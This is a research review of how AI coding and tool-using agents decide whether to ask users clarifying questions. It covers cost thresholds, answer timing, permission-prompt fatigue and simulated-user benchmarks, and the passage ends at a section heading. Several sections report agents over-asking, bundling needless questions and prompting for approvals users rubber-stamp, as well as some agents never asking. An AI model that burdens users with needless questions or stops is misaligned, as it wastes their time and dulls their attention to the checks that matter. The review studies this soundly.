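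1 − c_ℓ/c_w.

If a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, the threshold is 0.75. The threshold in the benchmark example was 0.8 because a correct guess earned 1 point, so a mistake scored five points below a correct result instead of four.

When the prompt did not mention costs, the models had very different thresholds for escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to each model's choices to find the prediction accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, and 56% for the smaller Qwen model and 81% for the larger one. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the line crossed the halfway mark above 100%, so they would have escalated most decisions even with a perfect prediction. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models did not know the costs. But a company that replaces one model with another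 from the same family could unintentionally get far more or far fewer questions.

To estimate how accurate the models believed they were, the researchers removed the statistic and measured how often each model escalated. They then worked out the accuracy that would have produced the same escalation rate with the statistic present. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The average self-estimate ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

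GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual average of 78%, but the estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one condition with Wikipedia comments. These estimates are inferred from the model's decisions to escalate, so a model that escalates for some other reason, such as general caution about loans, will appear to rate its own accuracy lower than it does.

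The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. The table shows the percentage of the time each model made the choice that minimises expected loss.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8 | 87.1 |

Stating the costs helped Qwen3.5-9B very little unless the model was also allowed to reason about them. Training helped more than stating the costs did. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the same model on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake, and compare the result with the cost of escalation. The trained model made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

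The trained model did much worse without the statistic. It used the same calculation but made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Its overall score fell to about 84%, and at a cost ratio of four to one it chose correctly in only 48% to 68% of cases. So a model can learn the arithmetic of the decision fairly easily and still lack a usable estimate of p. A coding agent choosing between two branches has no statistic to copy, so its situation is more like the harder version of the test.

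The setting is also simpler than most agent work. Each decision has two options, the costs are known, and the human's recorded choice is defined as correct. In a real project, the user may misread the question or give an answer that doesn't settle it, so q can be below 1.

### How the value of an answer changes during a run

The rule treats q as fixed, but an answer may help less after an agent has built half the project on a wrong assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this by controlling when the answer arrived.

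The forced-answer experiment used 84 versions of tasks with some information removed, taken from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro. The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the harness inserted a user message containing the missing information, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." This message came after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model needed with complete instructions. For comparison, the agents also worked with complete instructions from the start and without ever receiving the missing information. Four models took part, though only three of them on TheAgentCompany and SWE-Bench Pro, for a total of 6,048 runs.

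The table gives pass@3 for tasks missing either the goal (what the agent should deliver) or the input (the data it should use).

| When the information came | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| After 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
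| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while an answer about inputs keeps its value until about halfway. The MCP-Atlas results support the claim about goals. An agent that gets the answer at 10% does nearly as well as one given complete instructions, but by 30% most of the gain is gone.

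The rest of the table is less consistent. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about inputs at 30% or 50% raised the pass rate only from 0.33 to 0.36, so most of its value had disappeared by then too. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about the goal was still worth 25 points at 90%. Late answers of every kind gave better results there than no answer, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none. The results on TheAgentCompany are inconclusive because agents passed no more than 29% of its tasks even with complete instructions.

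The samples are small, with 18 to 28 combinations of task and model in each column. The gain was statistically significant only for tasks that fail without the missing information, and only when the answer concerned goals or constraints and came within the first 30% of the run. No result for inputs was significant. The safest reading is that early answers about the goal help a lot in short tool-using tasks, and that the pattern elsewhere is uncertain.

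The explanation that Gulati and colleagues offer is still useful. Let C(t) be the share of the actions taken by time t that depend on the missing information. If the agent cannot undo those actions, then

value of an answer at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

A wrong goal affects nearly every action from the start, so C rises quickly. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file and the agents assumed JSON. When the answer came 50% of the way through the run, two of the three models had to discard between three and five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format. If an agent can revise its work, as it often can with a code patch, the bound does not apply and the run may still succeed after a late answer.

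Asking immediately also has a drawback, because p can rise while the agent works. In another task, the instruction mentioned a customer database without naming the table. Agents listed the tables, looked at their columns and eventually found the right table. Asking at the first step would have saved some searching, but the user would have had to supply something the agent could find. Gulati and colleagues recommend checking the goal within the first few actions and asking about inputs slightly later. OpenAI's planning prompt for Codex uses much the same order.

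In a second experiment, three of the models could decide for themselves when to ask questions in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came on average 43% of the way through the run for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. The prompt strongly encouraged asking, as it warned that the task might lack critical information and told the agents to use the question tool. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of sessions, compared with Claude's 11%. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison whether Claude's questions were better.

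### What questions cost the user

The remaining term is c, and the best evidence about it comes from permission prompts. Claude Code originally asked before every shell command and file change, a default that Anthropic calls "purposefully conservative" in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and describes a resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

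A 93% approval rate has two possible explanations. Users may have read the prompts and found nearly all the actions acceptable, in which case the prompts changed the outcome about 7% of the time. Suppose a correct action is worth 1, a wrong action does harm L, each prompt subtracts 0.1, and every refusal leads to the correct action. Under the rule, a prompt is then worthwhile only if 0.07 × (1 + L) > 0.1, which means L must be above roughly 0.43. Deleting a branch would meet that threshold, but a small edit that the user can reverse would not. Alternatively, users may have clicked without reading, in which case the prompts hardly raised the chance of a good result.

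Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has evidence for the second explanation. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and once in each session replaced a permission prompt with one for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

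The decline suggests that c includes more than the seconds a user spends on one prompt. Each needless prompt also makes the user less likely to answer the next one carefully, which lowers q for the questions that matter. This evidence is limited because the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care, and because Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default on several plans. In auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

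By August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Plans involve choices that users are likely to have views on, and they come up less often than requests to run a command. The figures for permission prompts may therefore exaggerate the burden of a good clarifying question, which is a different kind of request. Anthropic's data has no comparable measurement for questions about missing information.

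Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The gap widened as tasks became harder. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a blog post about the study, the software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

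When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of these stops, only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Another 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to get test results or diagnostic information, 12% to request credentials or access, and 11% to get approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Some of those interruptions may have happened where the agent should have asked, though the data don't show whether it could have known to ask.

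The rule would predict a higher rate on complex tasks if such tasks leave more to guess. But the rate alone doesn't show whether the individual questions were worth asking. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the numbers. The sessions were also interactive, with a median turn of about 45 seconds, so the user was often close at hand and a question delayed the work far less than it would if the reply took hours.

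The study also gives a rough idea of L. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude judged this from limited context, and an action can be hard to reverse without being irreversible. Even so, the figure supports letting agents do most of their work without asking. For a large majority of single actions, a wrong guess probably wastes little more than the time needed to redo the action, so the argument for asking depends on the small share where the loss would be large.

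## How test makers remove information and simulate someone who answers

Tests of unclear requests are older than tool-using agents. ClariQ and AmbigQA, both from 2020, use questions with several valid readings. ClariQ tests composing a clarifying question, while AmbigQA tests answering factual questions. *CLAMBER* (2024) added about 12,000 queries covering many types of ambiguity and found that language models had difficulty both recognising and clarifying it. In *LHAW* (2026), Pu, Lee and colleagues object that ClariQ and AmbigQA rely on short exchanges in which asking a question has almost no downside.

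### From a complete task to an incomplete one

Pu and colleagues at Scale AI built LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows) to remove information from benchmark tasks. They took tasks from MCP-Atlas, TheAgentCompany and SWE-Bench Pro, the same three benchmarks that Gulati and colleagues used to study the timing of answers. They kept only tasks that agents could do with full instructions or, for TheAgentCompany, tasks on which agents reached at least half of the checkpoints on average. If an agent later fails, the cause is more likely to be the missing information than a lack of skill.

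1. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the complete instruction and marks each piece of information that could be removed, such as a filename or a date range. It assigns each piece to the goal, the constraints, the input or the context.
2. The same model gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task goes if the agent uses a wrong value. Guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one.
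3. The model writes new versions of the instruction without one or two of the important pieces.
4. Agents attempt each new version several times, and the results determine its label.

The ranking in the second step uses the formula

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

The name of a file the agent has to create gets a priority of 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent cannot work out the right one. An input file the agent could find by listing a folder has a guessability of 0.5, which halves its priority. A detail with an obvious default gets a priority of 0.

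Test makers can delete a piece of information or replace it with a vague or generic phrase. One task asks the agent to format a spreadsheet and make the header cells sky blue, with an exact colour code. Deletion leaves only an instruction to change the background colour. The vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", and the generic one for "an appropriate color". Pu and colleagues compared the three methods on candidate tasks from TheAgentCompany. Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6% of the tasks with deletions at least once in three attempts, 27.5% of the generic ones and 19.2% of the vague ones. They suggest that a phrase such as "the file" can lead an agent to a confident wrong assumption, while a deletion may make the gap easier to notice. The published benchmark uses deletion.

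The labels depend on which of a task's checkpoints the agent had passed when each run ended:

- A variant is outcome-critical if the agent fails every run.
- It is divergent if the agent succeeds at least once but the runs end differently.
- It is benign if every run ends in the same successful state.

Some deletions create a different task instead of an incomplete one. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", the agent can follow the new instruction exactly and still fail the original checks. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for such cases and discarded them. The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro supply 100 each, and TheAgentCompany supplies 85 from only 13 original tasks.

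Labelling a gap by its effect avoids arguments about whether a sentence sounds ambiguous. But the label then depends on the agent and on luck, because an agent that sometimes guesses right can still fail every run by chance. With nobody to ask, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% of the SWE-Bench Pro variants labelled outcome-critical at least once in three attempts, while GPT-5.2 passed none. GPT-5.2 also passed every variant with either of the other two labels. Its results match the labels exactly, which is what we would expect if its own runs had determined them.

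### How much an answer recovered

Pu and colleagues tested the agents on the incomplete tasks with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table gives pass@3, in percent, on two of the benchmarks. The last column gives the percentage of runs with the tool in which the agent used it.

| Benchmark and model | Complete task | Incomplete, no user | Incomplete, with user | Asked |
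|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 93 | 69 | 73 | 12 |
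| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 87 | 73 | 72 | 0 |

On MCP-Atlas, the simulated user helped every model recover between two fifths and two thirds of what it had lost. On TheAgentCompany, the gains were only four to seven points. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points and the other models gained little or nothing, which is unsurprising given how seldom they asked.

If GPT-5.2's failures determined which SWE-Bench Pro variants count as outcome-critical, some of those failures were bad luck, and a second set of runs would have gone better even without a user. Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro, yet its average checkpoint score was seven points higher when it had the tool for asking. That difference must be due to chance or to the wording that came with the tool, so gains of a few points elsewhere may not come from the answers.

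The wording also matters for the rates of asking. The instructions told agents that an automatic grader would look for exact answers, that the task might be missing critical information, and that they should use the tool to ask for it. The last column therefore shows how often agents asked after being warned that information might be missing.

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the runs that contained questions. It found over-asking in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs, compared with 22% for Sonnet 4.5, 15% for Opus 4.5, 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also judged that GPT-5.2 had misread the user's answer in 30% of its runs, compared with 8% to 22% for the others, but this is a broad category that includes missing something the answer only implied.

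The most common fault was poor question quality, which the judge found in 97% of GPT-5.2's runs, mainly because the agent put several questions into one message. Some users might prefer that to being interrupted several times. In runs where agents asked questions, the judge also found that they asked too little 21% to 31% of the time, depending on the model, and more often when the task failed.

A short description of the user in the prompt could change how often the agent asked questions. When the prompt described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to help, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. When it described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, Sonnet asked 124. Access to the user raised Sonnet's average checkpoint score by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. It was sensible for Sonnet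 to ask the busy executive less, although the benchmark did not deduct points for questions.

### What the simulated user knows and may reveal

LHAW's simulated user is another language model, GPT-4.1 by default. It receives the complete instruction, the incomplete version and a list of the removed details. If the agent asks about a removed detail, the simulated user gives the exact value. For other questions, it tells the agent to use its best judgement. On MCP-Atlas, it instead says that it isn't sure or can't remember, and it isn't allowed to explain how to do the task. If a message contains several questions, it answers the ones it can.

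"Use your best judgement" gives the agent permission to choose, but "I can't remember" gives it neither an answer nor permission. After the second reply, an agent about to do something irreversible would have good reason to stop.

τ-bench, a widely used customer service benchmark from 2024, includes conversation in every task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup, in which a simulated customer has instructions, such as to return an item or change a flight, and the agent has a database, tools and company policies. The agent has to get the details from the customer. A run passes if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the information the customer was supposed to receive. As in the release-branch example, asking a good question can help the agent pass, but a run that passes through a lucky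 guess gets the same score.

In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) criticise τ-bench for giving its simulated customer too much freedom. The customer can steer the conversation and decide when it ends, so it is hard to tell whether the agent or the customer caused a failure. Their own benchmark has 516 tasks in a simulated environment with nine everyday apps, including versions of Amazon and Spotify. In some tasks, the instruction leaves a choice open. In others, the user asks for something impossible, such as forwarding an email to an address that does not exist, or the agent has to get approval before a costly step. In 210 tasks, the agent faces two or three of these problems.

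The simulated user in AppWorld-UL has a fixed list of questions and answers. If it decides that the agent's question matches one on the list, it gives the answer in natural language. Otherwise, it deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself". For the old release branch, the list might contain the question "Which branch should be deleted?" and the answer "release-1". An agent that asked whether to make a backup first would have to decide for itself.

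This list also makes it possible to score the agent's questions. In the main score, a run passes only if the final state is correct and the agent asked every required question, so an agent that guessed the right release branch would fail. Chen and colleagues do not penalise extra questions, because some may be reasonable, but this means an agent could ask about everything without losing points. The score also depends on the simulated user recognising a required question when the agent words it differently.

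The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, passed 48.6% of the tasks, and one with GPT-5.5 passed 41.8%. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 under two other conditions, judging only the final state. It passed 78.1% of tasks with all the answers in its prompt, but only 12.8% with a user who refused to reveal them, confirming that agents can seldom find or guess what the user knows. GPT-5.5 passed 85.3% of the original tasks, before the researchers changed them, so most of the difficulty comes from having to get the information out of the user.

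In passing runs, agents asked all the required questions, and 80% to 91% of the questions they asked were required. In failed runs, they asked only 37% to 40% of the required questions. The design of the tasks partly explains this difference, since an agent can rarely pass without the answers.

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) turns the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified into conversations. A language model rewrote each issue's title as a vague opening request and removed details that would let an agent avoid the conversation. King and Flanigan then reviewed every request by hand and changed 13% of them. The simulated user is given the full text of the issue but not the solution or the tests, and it cannot run code. A second pass checks each reply for invented facts. The score is still the share of tasks whose tests pass.

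To test whether the replies mattered, King and Flanigan ran 50 of the tasks with a user who answered every message with "the user is not available." With only the vague request and the code to work from, GPT-5 mini solved 40% of the tasks, down from 68%, and GPT-5 solved 44%, down from 58%.

More questions did not always help. In one task, which an engineer could finish in under 15 minutes, GPT-5 mini asked two useful questions. GPT-5 sent a long list of questions, and the user answered only two. GPT-5 did not follow up on how the program should handle improper input, and it wrote code that ignored such input when the user wanted an error.

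A simulated user can also supply information without being asked. In *SWE-DIVE* (2026), the simulated user splits an existing benchmark task into parts, gives the agent the first one, and then writes a new request at each turn. This tests whether an agent can work with instructions that arrive gradually, but it is a weaker test of whether the agent would have noticed missing information.

### Do artificial gaps resemble real ones?

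LHAW removes one or two details from a carefully written instruction, favouring details that are critical and hard to guess. Real users may leave out many details at once, most of which may not matter. Deletion can also leave traces that a real request would not have. The spreadsheet task originally required all values to be horizontally centred in their cells. After the deletion, the instruction is to "make sure all cell values are in their cells", which could alert the agent that something is missing. The summarised issues in Ambig-SWE, another coding benchmark, and the planted blockers in HiL-Bench are also artificial.

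Microsoft's *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) uses data from a popular chat-based coding assistant to rewrite formal GitHub issues in the style of its users' requests. The researchers did this for SWE-bench Verified, the TypeScript part of Multi-SWE-bench, and a private C# benchmark. They conclude that the public benchmarks overestimate some models' abilities by more than 50% over baseline performance, and the private one by about 10% to 16%. These are relative differences, not percentage points.

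The result supports the view that formal issues help an agent more than ordinary chat requests do. It does not show how much of the difference an agent could recover by asking a question, because a request can be harder for reasons other than a missing fact. The change may be smaller on the private benchmark because models recognise the wording of well-known public issues, but the programming language and the tasks also differ.

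Real issues also lack information. King and Flanigan cite the human screening for SWE-bench Verified, which found that 76% of the original benchmark's issues were at least somewhat underspecified and 39% were too vague to show what a successful solution would look like. They also cite SWE-chat, a study of real coding sessions, in which users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time and agents sought clarification only 1–2% of the time. Users therefore seem to supply much of the missing information by correcting the agent. The simulated users in LHAW and AppWorld-UL respond only to the agent's questions, so these tests leave out unprompted corrections, a common way for real users to fill in missing information.

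### Are simulated users like people?

The most extensive comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

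The simulated users were more cooperative than people. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's. A simulated customer would often give a name, an email address and an order number in one message, where a person might write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah." People were also more likely to accuse the agent of being unhelpful. Zhou and colleagues measured much of this by matching words and patterns, so the figures are approximate.

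The simulated users and the people had the same task instructions, but the simulated users volunteered more of what they knew. The comparison does not show how an agent copes with a customer who doesn't know the answer or hasn't decided.

Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench's checker marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passed, which raises a doubt about the checker. Some of the disagreement may arise because participants can overlook errors in the database, or because the checker accepts only one outcome.

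Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated users can both understate and overstate how often an agent succeeds with real people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had passed three of the five runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. Some of the difference would appear in any second set of runs, because the researchers sorted the tasks by those same five results, and extreme results tend to be partly luck.

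The agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. With human users, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English, so no single simulated customer could represent both groups. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also reports consistent differences between people and simulated users.

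A simulated user who volunteers too much undermines a test of asking, because the agent no longer needs to ask. LHAW and AppWorld-UL avoid this by making the user withhold details. But their users reply at once and nearly always accurately, while a real user may misunderstand the question or not answer until the next morning. In the decision rule, q is probably too high and c too low, so these tests may overstate the value of asking in practice.

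The makers' own checks only partly address this. Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 replies to judge whether a person with the same knowledge would respond similarly, and found four errors. King and Flanigan checked whether the simulated user stuck to the issue, its goal and its abilities in 120 conversations, and found no faults in 97.5% of them. Neither check compared the replies with those of real users doing the same tasks.

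Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the agents still rank in the same order.

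## Whether coding agents notice that information is missing

A simulated user can help only an agent that asks. Pu and colleagues warned their agents that a task might lack critical information, so their results provide little evidence about whether an agent would notice a gap without the warning. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this ability separately in *Ambig-SWE*. In one experiment, they made coding agents ask questions and measured how much the answers helped. In another, they let the agents choose whether to ask, to see if they would ask about incomplete tasks but not complete ones.

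### Full issues and short ones

The researchers treated the original texts of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified as complete. They told GPT-4o to write a short version of each that conveyed the general problem but left out so much that a coding agent could not solve it. On average, 18% of an issue's words remained. One short version says that a method fails on byte input in Python 3 while a related method accepts it, but doesn't name the method.

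Agents worked on the issues in three settings:

- In the Full setting, the agent had the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and could not ask questions.
- In the Hidden setting, it had only the short issue, and its instructions did not mention questions.
- In the Interaction setting, it had the short issue and could question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full issue, the discussion and a list of the files that needed changing.

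When Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method failed on byte input, the user answered `Header.fromstring`. If the user's material did not contain an answer, the user replied, "I don't have that information."

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested six models in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Three were from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4), and the others were Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 3 Coder.

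### When the agent has to ask

In the experiment on the value of answers, the researchers told the agent in its prompt that the user was holding back helpful details. They required it to start by asking for them and let it ask at most three times. Qwen 3 Coder still tended to skip the questions, so the researchers added a phase in which it could only ask questions.

With the simulated user's answers, agents solved up to 74% more issues than in the Hidden setting. A 74% gain would take an agent from solving 20 of 100 short issues to solving about 35. All six models did significantly better with the simulated user than without it, but significantly worse than with the full issues.

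With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. These percentages compare overall success rates, so they don't measure how much of the lost performance the answers restored.

The results for Sonnet 4 are less certain than they look. Running it was expensive, so it attempted only 100 of the 500 issues in the Hidden setting. The paper's text also gives its success rate in the Interaction setting as 41.8%, but combining the groups in a table gives about 62%.

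Part of the benefit came from information that the agents could have found themselves. Depending on the model, they obtained the locations of the files to change in 9% to 31% of issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of issues with these locations and 38% without them, while Sonnet 4 solved 67% and 61%. The agents chose when to ask for locations, so these differences may partly reflect which issues they asked about. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the locations, and often searched the project for files that the user had already named.

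The Hidden setting may also overstate what an agent can do without an answer. In a task about two-digit years, Qwen recalled internet and programming standards, assumed the existing cutoff year was wrong, and happened to be right. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say data leakage may also explain success on short issues, since a model may have seen these public issues in training.

More recent models also do much better when they have to ask. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. Its instructions require the agent to clarify critical details with a simulated client before writing any code. The agent passes a task only if the finished software passes every test.

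| Model | No client | Client answers questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The first column shows that these agents could seldom guess what the client wanted. The client's answers closed 62% of the gap between Luna's score with no client and its score with complete requirements, and 52% of the same gap for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of tasks with the client's help, the highest score of the nine models tested.

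Li, Wang and colleagues also quizzed each agent about the requirements in a separate run, after its conversation with the client. Depending on the model, the agents wrongly explained between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed. Agents can therefore lose information even after the client has given it to them. An agent that asks questions because it was instructed to has not shown that it would have noticed the missing information on its own.

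### When the agent may choose

In the detection experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either the full or the short version of an issue, at random, and let them decide whether to ask. They varied the encouragement in the prompt:

- The neutral prompt told the agent to ask concise questions if anything was unclear, and otherwise to go ahead.
- The moderate prompt told it to check first that it had all the key information, and to skip questions only if it was absolutely sure.
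- The strong prompt told it that success depended on having every relevant detail and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

A false positive means the agent asked a question about a full issue, and a false negative means it didn't ask about a short one. Each table cell gives accuracy, followed in brackets by the false positive and false negative rates, all in percent.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
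|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 (8, 44) | 74 (10, 42) | 89 (3, 18) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 (0, 81) | 84 (24, 9) | 76 (36, 10) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54 (0, 97) | 57 (2, 90) | 63 (6, 66) |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 (30, 31) | 57 (8, 83) | 51 (4, 94) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 (46, 57) | 47 (95, 9) | 52 (93, 6) |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50 (0, 100) | 50 (0, 100) | 50 (0, 100) |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked for clarification under any prompt. It was 50% accurate only because not asking was correct for the fully specified issues. Llama asked about nearly every issue under the moderate and strong prompts, and was no more accurate than Qwen.

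Strong encouragement helped Claude Sonnet 4 distinguish short issues from full ones. It asked questions about 82% of the short issues, up from 56% under the neutral prompt, and asked fewer needless questions. Sonnet 3.5 did best with moderate encouragement, because the strong prompt only made it ask more often about full issues. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement grew, and the researchers do not explain why.

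Even the neutral prompt tells the agent it may ask questions. In the Hidden setting, which had no such instruction, all the models worked alone by default. Detection scores under the neutral prompt are therefore probably higher than they would be without that instruction.

The burden on users depends on how many of their tasks are incomplete. Suppose that 10 in every 100 tasks lack something important. At the rates in the table, Claude Sonnet 4 under the neutral prompt would ask about roughly 6 of those 10 tasks and 7 of the 90 complete ones, so more than half of the tasks it asked about would already be complete. Under the strong prompt, it would ask about 8 incomplete tasks and 3 complete ones. Sonnet 3.5 under the strong prompt would ask about 9 incomplete tasks and 32 complete ones, so its user might soon stop reading the questions.

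### The same hint for search agents

Encouragement has a similar effect on some models from 2026. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoBench, a set of 211 mainly Chinese questions that require several linked web searches. The researchers made one to three steps of each question ambiguous or factually wrong. For example, a description might fit several works by the same author, or might not say which version of something the user means. A simulated user has a clue that resolves each problem.

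The table shows results for six of the eleven models, without and with a hint in the prompt to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary. Detection F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's questions that were warranted and the share of ambiguous steps it reached where it asked about the right thing.

| Model | Correct final answers (%) | Detection F1 (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
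| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1 → 50.2 | 61.9 → 73.9 | 0.84 → 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 → 53.1 | 64.5 → 75.6 | 0.81 → 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8 → 38.9 | 48.9 → 68.9 | 0.58 → 1.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5 → 38.9 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 0.64 → 1.10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.4 → 38.4 | 44.2 → 69.8 | 0.49 → 1.19 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3 → 14.6 | 16.0 → 51.8 | 0.07 → 0.42 |

The tasks contain an average of 2.2 problems each, so even the model that asked most often asked about fewer than half of the problems without a hint. However, an agent that fails early never reaches the later problems, so agents missed fewer chances to ask than this comparison implies.

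Across the ten models with results for both prompts, the hint raised detection F1 from 45.3% to 64.9% but raised the share of correct final answers only from 28.6% to 33.7%. With the hint, Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions but did not answer more tasks correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose 12 points with the hint, compared with 40 points when the researchers removed the ambiguity from the questions. Noticing more of the gaps evidently recovers only part of the lost accuracy, because the agent still has to ask the right question, use the answer and complete the remaining steps.

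### Short text as a clue

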